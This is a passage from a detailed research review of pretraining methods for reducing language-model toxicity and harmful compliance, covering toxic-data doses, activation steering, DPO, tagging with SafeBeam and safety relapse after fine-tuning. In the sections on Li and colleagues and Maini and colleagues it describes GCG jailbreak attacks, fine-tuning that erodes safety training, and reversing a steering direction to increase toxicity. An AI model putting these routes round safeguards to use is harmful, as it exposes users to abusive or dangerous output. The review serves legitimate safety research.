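The text gives the amount of late training in the last row as 3.3 billion tokens in one place and as 300 or 330 million elsewhere. The larger figure is the budget for the whole training run, so it is almost certainly a mistake for 330 million. The text also describes early feedback as two to three times as effective as late feedback on 300 million tokens, but the scores differ by a factor of only 1.8. Korbak repeats both statements in his thesis.

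The experiment is good evidence that a model does not easily lose what it learned from 1.66 billion tokens or more of ordinary text. The late phases were also large, at 10 or 50 percent of the training budget. Fine-tuning used between 0.1 and 1.6 percent in the instruction-tuning work that Korbak and colleagues cite for comparison.

Two other differences may explain part of the gap, though. The late models saw less labelled text, so their disadvantage could come from the amount of feedback instead of its timing. The late conditional models also had to learn two new control tokens. Their toxicity and general ability both got worse when these were introduced, and the disruption was noticeable for the first 100 million training tokens, almost a third of the shorter late phase.

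The late training also differed greatly from the training that turns a model into an assistant. It used the same web text as before, with feedback added, and included no conversations or instructions. The team tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good output and was then the leading way to train assistants, but left it out because the results were not competitive with the other late methods. Their implementation may have worked badly on such a small model. So the experiment does not show that modern post-training fails to correct toxicity, or that the benefits of conditional training would survive it.

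Results from models with 124 million parameters are also hard to extrapolate to larger ones. Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models forget their training data less, which would make their behaviour harder to correct late in training. But larger models may also learn new behaviour from fewer examples, which would make correction easier.

### What larger models have added

According to the 2024 review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, little research had examined how pretraining with feedback scales with model size or the amount of feedback. Prabhumoye and colleagues and Google's PaLM 2 developers used labels in larger models, but neither compared adding labels early in training with adding them late. Maini and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, using harm tags in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

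In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing separately from the effect of amount, though they studied values and harmful requests instead of toxicity. They added short first-person reflections, written to follow a set of principles, to about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only in the final stage. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning.

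The early model did better on two measures of its values. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, it chose the risky option less often than the late model. The gap was about 4 percentage points for models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens. On the harder questions about the principles themselves, the early model led by about 7 points at the smaller scale and 14 at the larger. These results support Korbak and colleagues' view that early feedback helps for reasons beyond its amount, and suggest that experiments on small models may underestimate the benefit.

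The late reflections worked as well as the early ones, or slightly better, for resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers. Minder and colleagues also found that the advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers had the same reflective style as the pretraining text. Further training on chemistry material raised the attack success rate on one test from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent, and early reflections gave no clear protection, though the early models kept their lead on values. The benefit of starting early may therefore depend on the behaviour and on the later training.

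Sam and colleagues found that introducing harm tags early in pretraining was better than introducing them later only when the generation method used the tags to discard harmful continuations. This fits the 2023 results, since conditional training also uses its labels during generation. With ordinary text generation, models were safest when the full package of tags, rewritten text and examples of refusals began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and this remained true after instruction tuning. But these models had trained only on safe text before the package began, while Korbak and colleagues' late models had trained on unlabelled toxic text. Sam and colleagues' experiment is therefore a poor test of late correction, because their models had nothing to unlearn.

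Labels added late in training can also help. Cui and colleagues added quality labels to the code that a 12-billion-parameter model read after it had already trained on 12 trillion tokens. The model then solved 65.8 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 55.2 percent after the same late training without labels. The experiment didn't include a model trained with labels from the start, so it can't show whether they would have helped more. It may also be easier for a model to learn to write better code than to lose a habit.

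Castillo and colleagues, who feed labels to the model through a separate input, give the clearest sign that control learned in pretraining can survive training as an assistant. They used supervised fine-tuning to train their 3-billion-parameter model on conversations, then steered it towards a chosen concept while an adversary wrote prompts to remove that concept. The model kept 92 percent of the effect. Two versions of Pythia, an open model of similar size, learned to follow steering instructions only during fine-tuning and kept 85 and 73 percent.

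A second adversary, trained by reinforcement learning, removed 2 of 37 concepts from the new model, compared with 21 of 47 and 11 of 33 from the two versions of Pythia. The separate input may account for much of this difference, and Korbak and colleagues' models had no such input. The concepts tested did not include toxicity.

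## Adding 4chan posts in measured amounts: Li and colleagues, 2025

The filtering and labelling experiments of 2021 to 2023 measured toxic output in base models. Li and colleagues, at Harvard, also measured it after detoxification. Their base models became more toxic as the amount of toxic text in pretraining rose, but after the same detoxification, a model pretrained on a moderate amount was less toxic than one pretrained on clean text alone.

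The team trained Olmo-1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on six corpora. Each had the same amount of clean text from C4, plus enough 4chan text to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the total. They trained two models per corpus, with different random seeds. They went up to 25 percent to make sure the best proportion fell within the range, not because they recommend using that much. Because the amount of clean text is constant, this is the most direct experiment on how the amount of toxic text in pretraining affects a language model.

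### Why toxic text might make a model easier to correct

For every token it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, and activations further along that direction indicate a stronger presence of the concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022, a model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap instead of being perpendicular.

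Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = the maximum, over all other features j, of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. The result is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula takes the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones.

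For example, three features spread evenly in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is nearly perpendicular to both, at 80 and 100 degrees, the third has an entanglement of 0.17 and the other two have 0.94. One concept can therefore become less entangled while others become more entangled.

When directions overlap, editing the activations to suppress one concept also affects others. Moving the activations 2 units along the toxicity direction also moves them 1.6 units along any direction with a cosine of 0.8 to it, but only 0.4 units along one with a cosine of 0.2. The team suspected that a model trained on a filtered corpus, which contains few toxic examples, would represent toxicity along directions it mainly uses for other concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then damage the model's representation of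 those concepts too.

They tested the idea on a toy model. Its data came from three Markov chains, which are processes where the current state sets the chances of the next one. The chains cycled through the same four states in different ways, and each produced four distinct sequences, so the model had 12 features to represent. It had only four dimensions to do so. For N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement can't be lower than

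√[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)],

which is 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions.

The team made one chain rarer than the other two, varied how rare it was, and trained ten models on each mixture. When the chain was very rare, its features were more entangled than those of the other chains. As its share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards the others' average of about 0.8. This supports adding examples of a rare concept, but the team stopped at the point where the concept was as common as the others, so the results don't show what happens when more is added.

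Merullo (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found similar evidence in real language models. The more often the two terms of a fact, such as France and Paris, appeared together in the pretraining data, the more likely the model was to represent the relation linearly. This is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than tone, but it fits the toy result.

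### What changed inside the base models

Li and colleagues looked for the same effect in Olmo using probes, simple linear classifiers trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. They ran 8,960 ToxiGen texts, which people had rated for toxicity, through the models and recorded the output of every attention head (a component that gathers information from earlier tokens) at the last token of each text. They then fitted a probe for each head on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest.

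Probes were more accurate on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than on the model trained on C4 alone. The average gain was small, between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, but probes reached high accuracy on more attention heads. Those heads matter most for the team's detoxification method.

Li and colleagues conclude that the concept of toxicity had become less entangled, but their probes don't quite show that. A direction can separate toxic text from harmless text with high accuracy and still overlap with other directions, and the team report no entanglement scores for the Olmo models. The probe results also don't explain why detoxification worked best at a dose of around 10 percent, because the models' ability to recognise toxic text kept improving as the dose rose. Something other than the quality of the representation must limit the benefit at higher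 doses.

The team also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 25 percent model. The 25 percent model's list includes "stupid" and "worst", but also "Jew" and "Jews", and the C4 model's list includes "Gay". Both directions therefore seem to encode some groups that are targets of abuse. Steering a model away from toxicity may also steer it away from mentioning those groups, a side effect that Xu and colleagues found with other detoxification methods. Li and colleagues measured the harm from detoxification as loss on general web text, which would reveal little of this problem.

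General ability barely changed with the dose. The team used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 percent, to compare checkpoints that had trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan text to 32.8 percent at a dose of 20 percent, then fell to 31.4 percent at a dose of 25 percent. The average on eight other tests was 51 or 52 percent at every dose. The small rise on MMLU, if it is real, may not be due to toxicity. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a model with 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, benefited even from extra web documents whose words had been shuffled.

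### Steering the activations

The team's main detoxification method was inference-time intervention, a form of activation steering that Kenneth Li and others had introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and works as follows:

1. Run labelled toxic and harmless texts through the model and record the activations of each attention head.
2. Find the direction in each head's activations that best separates the two kinds of text.
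3. Select the heads where this separation is most accurate. Li and colleagues used 30.
4. While the model writes, shift the activations of those heads away from the toxic side at every token.

In the original version of the method, the shift in the last step is

h′ = h − α × σ × v,

where h is the head's activation, v is the direction towards toxic text, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction, and α is the strength. If σ is 0.5, a strength of 8 moves the activation by 4 units. Li and colleagues used strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

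Li and colleagues compared steering against a simple prompt that asks for respectful, unbiased text. For each model, they generated continuations for 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, and rated them with Perspective API on a scale from 0 to 100. The earlier experiments reported toxicity probabilities, which can't be compared directly with these scores. They measured loss on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training corpus.

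| Method | ToxiGen, 0% 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% | Loss, 0% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
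| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without detoxification, the 10 percent model was clearly more toxic than the clean one, especially on RealToxicityPrompts. With any of the four treatments, it was less toxic on both datasets than the clean model given the same treatment. The unsteered models' scores on ToxiGen increased with the dose up to 20 percent. The steered models' scores fell until the dose reached 10 percent and then rose, but stayed below the steered clean model's score.

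Li and colleagues also tried MEDA and INST, the labelling methods of Prabhumoye and colleagues. INST scored 18.99 on ToxiGen but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than the untreated clean model. This is surprisingly weak for a method that lowered toxicity probability by 61 percent in 2023. If the team labelled only C4, there was probably too little toxic text for the model to learn much from the labels. Labelling the corpus with 10 percent 4chan text would have been a fairer test.

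In a final experiment with steering, the team attacked the models with GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to find a string of characters that makes it fulfil a harmful request. On 200 requests, the attack success rate was 80 percent for the clean model and 82 percent for the 10 percent model. Strong steering reduced these rates to 46 and 38.5 percent, respectively. The difference between the steered models is 15 requests, which could be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the 10 percent model's general predictions much more than the clean model's, and a damaged model may fail to give harmful answers because it writes badly.

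### Fine-tuning and preference training

Few developers steer activations in a finished product, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Li and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on general instructions, mathematics and code, and direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of preferred and rejected answers.

| Dose of 4chan text | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
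|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

After SFT, the advantage of toxic pretraining is small. The model pretrained with a 10 percent dose of 4chan posts scores 1.65 points lower on ToxiGen than the clean model, a difference that may be no larger than the variation between training runs. SFT reduced toxicity far more in the 10 percent model, lowering its score by 11.9 points compared with 2.1 for the clean model, but most of that drop only offset the 10 percent model's higher starting score.

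The advantage was large with DPO, which lowered the clean model's ToxiGen score only slightly, from 41.40 to 38.86, but cut the 10 percent model's score from 49.50 to 27.45. On RealToxicityPrompts, the 10 percent model ended at less than half the clean model's score. The advantage peaked at 10 or 15 percent and was smaller at 20 percent, though the 20 percent model still ended up less toxic than the clean one.

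The team measured toxicity immediately after post-training and did not fine-tune the models further to see whether it returned, so the results only partly show whether toxicity persists. This is a notable gap, because the study was motivated partly by evidence that such behaviour can return. A model trained on about 2 billion tokens of 4chan may have more toxic behaviour to return to. Anyone who can run the model themselves can also easily switch steering off, or reverse its sign and use the same clear direction to make the model more toxic.

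An experiment on image models gives a reason to test clean models for relapse too. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained text-to-image models on corpora with different shares of unsafe images, then fine-tuned them on a small set of safe ones. The share of unsafe output rose by 8.7 percentage points in the model that had seen no unsafe images, the largest increase of any condition at that corpus size. This may be because the original training images were synthetic and the fine-tuning images were real. A model trained from the start on real images, with the unsafe ones removed, also produced unsafe output more often than its counterpart trained on synthetic images (23.1 percent compared with 16.6).

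### Comparing models at equal loss

Li and colleagues say their experiments give a "definitive answer" on whether to filter toxic text from pretraining data. The evidence is more mixed if the comparison includes each treatment's drawbacks.

Steering at the same strength harmed the 10 percent model more than the clean model. Strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. The probability assigned to the correct next token fell to 54 percent of its previous value in the 10 percent model and 76 percent in the clean model, on a geometric average. Less entanglement should have made steering less harmful. One possible explanation is that the 10 percent model's activations vary more along the toxicity direction. If the shift is scaled by that variation, as in the original method, the same nominal strength would move them further.

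It is therefore fairer to compare models at about the same loss than at the same steering strength. The clean model with strong steering has a loss of 2.88, and the 10 percent model with medium steering has a loss of 2.85. Of these two, the 10 percent model is still far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.19 compared with 19.82, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.28 compared with 13.33. With gentler steering, the 10 percent model is less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts too. It scores 20.1 at a loss of 2.65, compared with about 23.9 for the clean model, estimated by interpolating between its results.

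ToxiGen is probably an easier test for steering. The team trained its probes on ToxiGen texts, so if the steering directions came from those probes, they would work best on that dataset. The 4chan posts may also have taught the model most about attacks on minorities, which is what ToxiGen covers.

The other methods give stronger evidence when the models are compared at similar loss. With prompting, both models have a loss of 2.62, and the 10 percent model is less toxic by 3 points on ToxiGen and 6 on RealToxicityPrompts. With DPO, the losses differ by only 0.02, and the 10 percent model is less toxic by 11 and 17 points on the same benchmarks. The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from DPO, although the paper's theory is about steering. That evidence would be stronger with error estimates for each dose.

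### How toxic the 4chan text was

Li and colleagues treat 4chan as almost completely toxic, but Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020), who collected the posts, report in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* that only 37 percent of those with text scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective API. On severe toxicity, a score that is less sensitive to friendly swearing, 27 percent were above 0.5. Their dataset contains 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board, written between June 2016 and November 2019.

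Li and colleagues could have selected only the toxic posts, since the dataset includes toxicity scores, but they don't describe doing so, and there may not have been enough of them. Their largest corpus had 5.6 billion more tokens than their smallest. To supply those tokens without repetition, the toxic posts would have to average about 115 tokens each, compared with 43 if they used every post with text. Forum posts are usually short, so the second figure is more plausible.

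If the 4chan posts Li and colleagues used were typical, and 0.6 percent of C4 is toxic, as Welbl and colleagues found, then a corpus with 10 percent 4chan text is roughly 4 percent toxic by the usual definition. At the highest dose, the corpus is just under 10 percent toxic. These estimates are rough because they combine scores for posts with scores for whole web pages and don't account for changes in the classifier. Still, 4 percent is close to the 4.3 percent that Gehman and colleagues found in GPT-2's corpus and the 4.14 percent that Prabhumoye and colleagues found in theirs. The best dose may therefore be about the amount of toxic text in an ordinary, lightly filtered corpus. That would be a reason to avoid strict filtering, but not a reason to add toxic text to a corpus that already has the usual amount.

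The 4chan posts also differ from C4 in much more than toxicity. Papasavva and colleagues describe a board with its own slang, short anonymous replies, and constant discussion of politics, where Donald Trump is the most frequently named entity. A model can learn to recognise this style as a whole. DPO teaches a model to write like a helpful assistant, so if most of the 10 percent model's toxicity is part of its 4chan style, DPO may remove both at once. The clean model's toxicity would be harder to remove because it is scattered through ordinary prose. If this explanation is right, toxic novels or news comments might not help in the same way.

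Li and colleagues do not report a comparison between models trained with added toxic posts and models trained with the same number of tokens from harmless posts. This control would be fairly easy to run, because about 63 percent of the scored posts are not toxic. If both kinds of posts made detoxification easier, the cause would be the forum's style or subject matter. Trhlik and colleagues used a similar control when they removed equal numbers of toxic and harmless sentences.

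Adding 4chan posts also increases the total amount of training text, which is a smaller concern. The equal-token check covers MMLU but not toxicity or detoxification. When 4chan posts make up 10 percent of the corpus, it is about 11 percent larger than the clean one. The extra text did not improve the model's loss on general web text, so it is unlikely to explain such large changes under DPO.

The exact doses and the size of the model are also somewhat uncertain because the reported figures are inconsistent. With 20.1 billion clean tokens, a corpus that is 25 percent 4chan text would have 26.8 billion tokens, but the stated maximum is 25.7 billion, which would make the 4chan share 22 percent. Adding 4chan text equal to 25 percent of the clean text would give 25.1 billion, which doesn't match either. Li and colleagues also describe their Olmo-1B as having 24 layers and a width of 1,024, but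 a standard transformer of that shape has about 0.4 billion parameters, not 1 billion. Neither discrepancy changes the direction of the results, but the best dose could be a few percentage points away from 10 percent.

### Whether the effect would last in larger models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication or a larger test of the effect. The original models were each trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, while OLMo-2-1B, a later model of about the same nominal size, was trained on around 4 trillion.

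*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that models become steerable gradually during pretraining, and at different times for different concepts. A model trained on the clean corpus may not have learned a clear toxicity direction after 20 billion tokens. If 0.6 percent of a 4-trillion-token corpus were toxic, it would contain 24 billion toxic tokens, more than the whole clean corpus in this experiment. If learning a clear direction depends on the number of toxic examples, long training would make added 4chan text unnecessary.

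If the share matters instead, the effect could last. Li and colleagues can't tell which matters, because the number and share of toxic tokens rise together in their design. Friedrich and colleagues separated the two in image models. Two of their corpora contained the same 96,000 unsafe images, but these made up 1.2 percent of one and 9.6 percent of the other. Models trained on them produced unsafe images 20.6 and 26.2 percent of the time, respectively. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share made almost no difference. The share therefore affects how often image models produce unsafe output, but whether it also affects how easily developers can correct a language model is still unknown.

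Research on steering supports part of the proposed mechanism. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that steering works better for concepts whose positive and negative examples are well separated in the activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that steering worked best when the differences between paired examples pointed in a consistent direction. The better probes in the 4chan model are therefore a plausible reason for its better steering. In an artificial test of superposition, Bhattarai and Alhanai also found that the true directions of well-separated features were estimated more accurately. More toxic examples could therefore help by making the toxicity direction easier to find, even if that direction overlaps with others as much as before.

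Developers can sometimes control how a model responds to a subject even after removing text about it from pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers removed medical text from pretraining and then trained 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. A model pretrained with individual medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. A model pretrained with whole medical documents removed refused both kinds of question at similar rates. The researchers argue that their findings don't contradict the toxicity result, because a model can recognize medical questions by their unfamiliar vocabulary but can't recognize toxic text that way.

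Like Li and colleagues, Maini and colleagues (2025) found a drawback to clean data, since training only on the safest text did harm. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) calls its findings consistent with those of Li and colleagues, but the helpful text it discusses showed AIs reasoning through high-stakes decisions and choosing aligned actions.

Pretraining text can also change the effect of DPO on models that refused harmful requests at similar rates beforehand. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained OLMo-2-1B on another 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web text, and another on harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After identical SFT, the two were about equally likely to refuse harmful requests. DPO on UltraFeedback then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2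 percentage points in the first and by 24.0 in the second, averaged over three random seeds. The smaller drop may be due to the critiques rather than the harmful text.

Li and colleagues also used UltraFeedback. Although it made their models less toxic, it made those of Lu and colleagues more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Li and colleagues ran their attack experiment only on base models, with and without steering, so the results don't show whether their least toxic DPO models had the same weakness.

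## Filtering, rewriting and tagging harmful web text: Maini and colleagues, 2025

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested their models for relapse, which Li and colleagues did not do. They pretrained models on web text in which they had deleted, rewritten or tagged the harmful parts, and gave every model the same safety training. Then they fine-tuned the models on arithmetic problems and checked how much of the safety training was left.

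Maini and colleagues measure the attack success rate on harmful requests. A model can politely explain how to commit fraud or rudely refuse to, so this rate is a poor measure of hostile language and isn't comparable with the toxicity scores of earlier experiments.

All the models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained with the recipe for SmolLM2, an open model. The corpus consists mainly of educational web pages, with mathematics, code and synthetic text.

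### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The team wrote a scoring guide for language models to apply to each page. A page gets the highest score that any part of it warrants.

| Score | Language | Other content with the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Respectful | Nothing unsafe |
| 1 | Mild profanity | Passing references to alcohol, mild romance |
| 2 | Minor personal insults, sarcasm | Mild medical, legal or financial advice without a disclaimer; brief mentions of politics or religion |
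| 3 | Stereotypes, insults to social groups | Non-graphic sexual content, moderate violence |
| 4 | Slurs, strong profanity aimed at people | Conspiracy theories, extremist beliefs, encouragement of self-harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, violent threats | Instructions for illegal acts, people's private data |

The scoring covers much more than toxicity. For example, a page that recommends a cough remedy without a disclaimer scores 2, the same as a page of petty insults.

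GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored a sample of pages, and the team trained a small classifier on about 10,000 labelled examples. A second model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, applied the scoring guide directly. Each page got the higher of the classifier's score and Qwen's, which catches more unsafe pages but also flags more harmless ones. Models that the team tried and rejected as scorers made some odd mistakes, such as giving a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses and citing self-harm and radiation.

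### Deleting, rewriting and refusing

The team kept the pages that scored 0. For pages with scores of 1 to 3, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model wrote a safer version in one of several formats, such as a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between parent and child. The team instructed the model to keep the facts, explain why the subject is sensitive, and make every sentence harmless even out of context. In one example, a page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a child asks her mother about the picture. The rewritten pages totaled over 100 billion tokens.

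The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why. Llama then rewrote these dialogues as articles with a moral lesson, which the team call moral education.

The ablation, an experiment that adds the ingredients one at a time, gave these results after safety training and arithmetic fine-tuning:

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine general tests |
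|---|---|---|
| All the raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given separately |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% | 42.9% |

The paper's text gives 20.0 percent for the last row, but two of its charts show 23.0, so the higher figure is probably right. Moral education brought the smallest gain by the paper's numbers, at 2.1 points (or 5.1 with the lower figure), compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals, although Maini and colleagues describe its gain as the largest.

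Filtering the raw text down to the safest pages is the only step that changes the amount of harmful text without adding anything else, and it made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text can't learn how to respond to it. That fits Li and colleagues' finding that models pretrained on some toxic text were easier to correct.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Deleting every page scored above 0 also shrinks the corpus and removes much of its text on medicine, law and politics. The average score on general tests barely changed, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause, but the loss of particular subjects could be. Training on the raw corpus with an equal number of harmless pages removed would have helped to separate these causes. The team also report no repeated pretraining runs, so some of the five-point difference may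 be chance.

In a follow-up by Sam and colleagues, from the same group, the base model trained only on safe text was again the least safe under ordinary text generation. But they compared it with models that had also seen rewritten text and refusals, not with one trained on raw text, so the result doesn't show whether training only on safe text is worse than training on raw text. The safe-only model also answered only 6.0 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 12.7 percent for a model that had the extra text from the start. So a model trained only on safe pages may know less, even if its average score over many tests doesn't show it.

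The later steps of the ablation are harder to interpret as effects of the amount of toxic text, because they add text that teaches the behaviour the test measures. The refusal dialogues train the model to refuse requests for malware, fraud and harassment, which are also typical of tests for harmful compliance. The team could have tested whether removing the harmful originals contributed anything by adding the same dialogues to the raw corpus. The rewriting step is more informative, since most rewritten pages contain no refusals, although they do contain warnings.

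### Tags scattered through harmful text

The last ingredient is a tag, a special token that marks text as potentially unsafe. Maini and colleagues inserted it at random positions throughout each harmful passage, at a rate of 5 percent of the passage's length, so a passage of 2,000 tokens gets 100 tags. They added no tags to safe text. Korbak and colleagues had instead put a control token in front of each sentence.

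Because the model learns to predict the tag like any other token, the probability it assigns to the tag at each point indicates how likely the passage is to be harmful. The best prediction is about a 5 percent chance that a tag comes next if the passage is certainly harmful, and about 2 percent if the passage has a 40 percent chance of being harmful.

A generation method called SafeBeam uses this estimate. It modifies beam search, which builds several candidate answers in parallel:

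1. Extend each unfinished answer with its most likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. Keep the most likely of the rest and repeat.

Suppose someone asks how to forge a doctor's note, and the search has room for two answers. With invented numbers, the candidates might look like this:

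| Start of the answer | Probability | Chance that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| First, copy the | 0.40 | 4% |
| You will need | 0.30 | 3% |
| That would be | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| I can't help | 0.10 | 0.2% |

Ordinary beam search would keep the first two. SafeBeam discards them and continues with the last two, although the model considers them less likely.

SafeBeam can still rank candidates in long answers, even if the signal fades, because it only compares them with each other and they have all gone equally long without a tag. The signal might fade because a tagged passage has only about a 5 percent chance of going 60 tokens without a tag, so 60 tokens without one are good evidence that the text is safe.

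The team tried tag rates of 3, 5 and 10 percent. They report that 5 percent gave the lowest attack success rate, but they don't say by how much.

With tags and SafeBeam, the attack success rate after arithmetic fine-tuning was 8.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent without SafeBeam. It's unclear how much of the drop is due to the tags. According to Sam and colleagues, who say they used the same settings, ordinary generation picks at random from the ten most likely tokens, whereas SafeBeam searches for a likely answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the search itself, and a run with plain beam search would have shown how much. The rate in the last row of the ablation is also 23.0 percent, so either the tags had no effect without SafeBeam or the model in that comparison had no tags.

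Maini and colleagues also tested whether tags need to be in the pretraining data. They took a model with ordinary pretraining and introduced the tags only during instruction tuning. After arithmetic fine-tuning, attacks on this model succeeded about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 8 percent for the model trained with tags from the start. They conclude that introducing such tags late does not make a model unlearn unsafe behaviour.

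The 22-point gap overstates the effect of timing. The 8 percent figure appears to come from the full method. If so, that model was also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which lowered the rate from 38.8 to 23.0 percent even without SafeBeam. Its training data also contained far more tags. A fairer comparison would use a model pretrained only on raw text with tags.

### The difference that disappears and returns

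The most important result comes from testing the models at three stages. The team first tested the base models by turning harmful requests into openings for them to complete. They tested every model again after training it on ordinary conversations and examples of refusals, and a third time after training it on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with no harmful content.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
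|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After arithmetic fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

When tested after safety training, the models showed almost no difference. Fine-tuning on arithmetic then multiplied the ordinary model's attack success rate by 24, bringing it close to the base model's. The paper calls the increase for safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam their rate rose from 0.7 to 23.0 percent.

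The paper's main comparisons, 44 percent against 11 for base models and 38.8 against 8.3 after fine-tuning, combine the effects of pretraining and SafeBeam. The first two columns isolate the effect of pretraining, which is smaller but similar at both stages. The rate is 35 percent lower in the base model and 41 percent lower after arithmetic fine-tuning. The tests at the two stages differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. Even so, the results are good evidence that post-training can hide a difference that pretraining created, and that harmless fine-tuning can reveal it again.

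The model trained on only the safest pages relapsed to 43.8 percent, further than the model trained on everything, so this result isn't evidence that exposure to harmful text causes the relapse. The models that relapsed less had also been trained on text about how to handle harmful subjects.

### Tests of the released model

Maini and colleagues released their model as SafeLM. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with the public SmolLM2. They gave both models the same kind of safety training, followed by one pass through GSM8K, and generated answers without SafeBeam, always choosing the most likely token. SafeLM's average attack success rate rose from 0.16 to 0.80 percent, while SmolLM2's rose from 2.58 to 14.16 percent.

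The models rank in the same order as in the original experiment, but the relapse is much smaller. SafeLM ended at 0.80 percent here and at 23.0 percent in the original test without SafeBeam. Differences in how tokens were chosen and how strong the fine-tuning was probably contributed. The attack success rate after fine-tuning therefore depends on the procedure as much as on the model.

SafeLM also resisted fine-tuning on harmful material. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the arithmetic problems with unsafe questions and answers, then tested the models on a separate set of unsafe questions. With a fifth of the problems replaced, SafeLM's attack success rate was 23.2 percent, lower than SmolLM2's 38.4 percent with no harmful examples.

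SafeLM averaged 27.4 percent across four general tests, compared with 48.0 for SmolLM2. Shang and colleagues suggest that safety pretraining may be the cause, but in the original results from Maini and colleagues, their model trained on raw text averages 27.7 percent on the same tests. Most of the gap must therefore come from other differences between the SafeLM and SmolLM2 pretraining runs. Those differences may also account for some of SafeLM's advantage in safety, because SmolLM2 is not a matched control.

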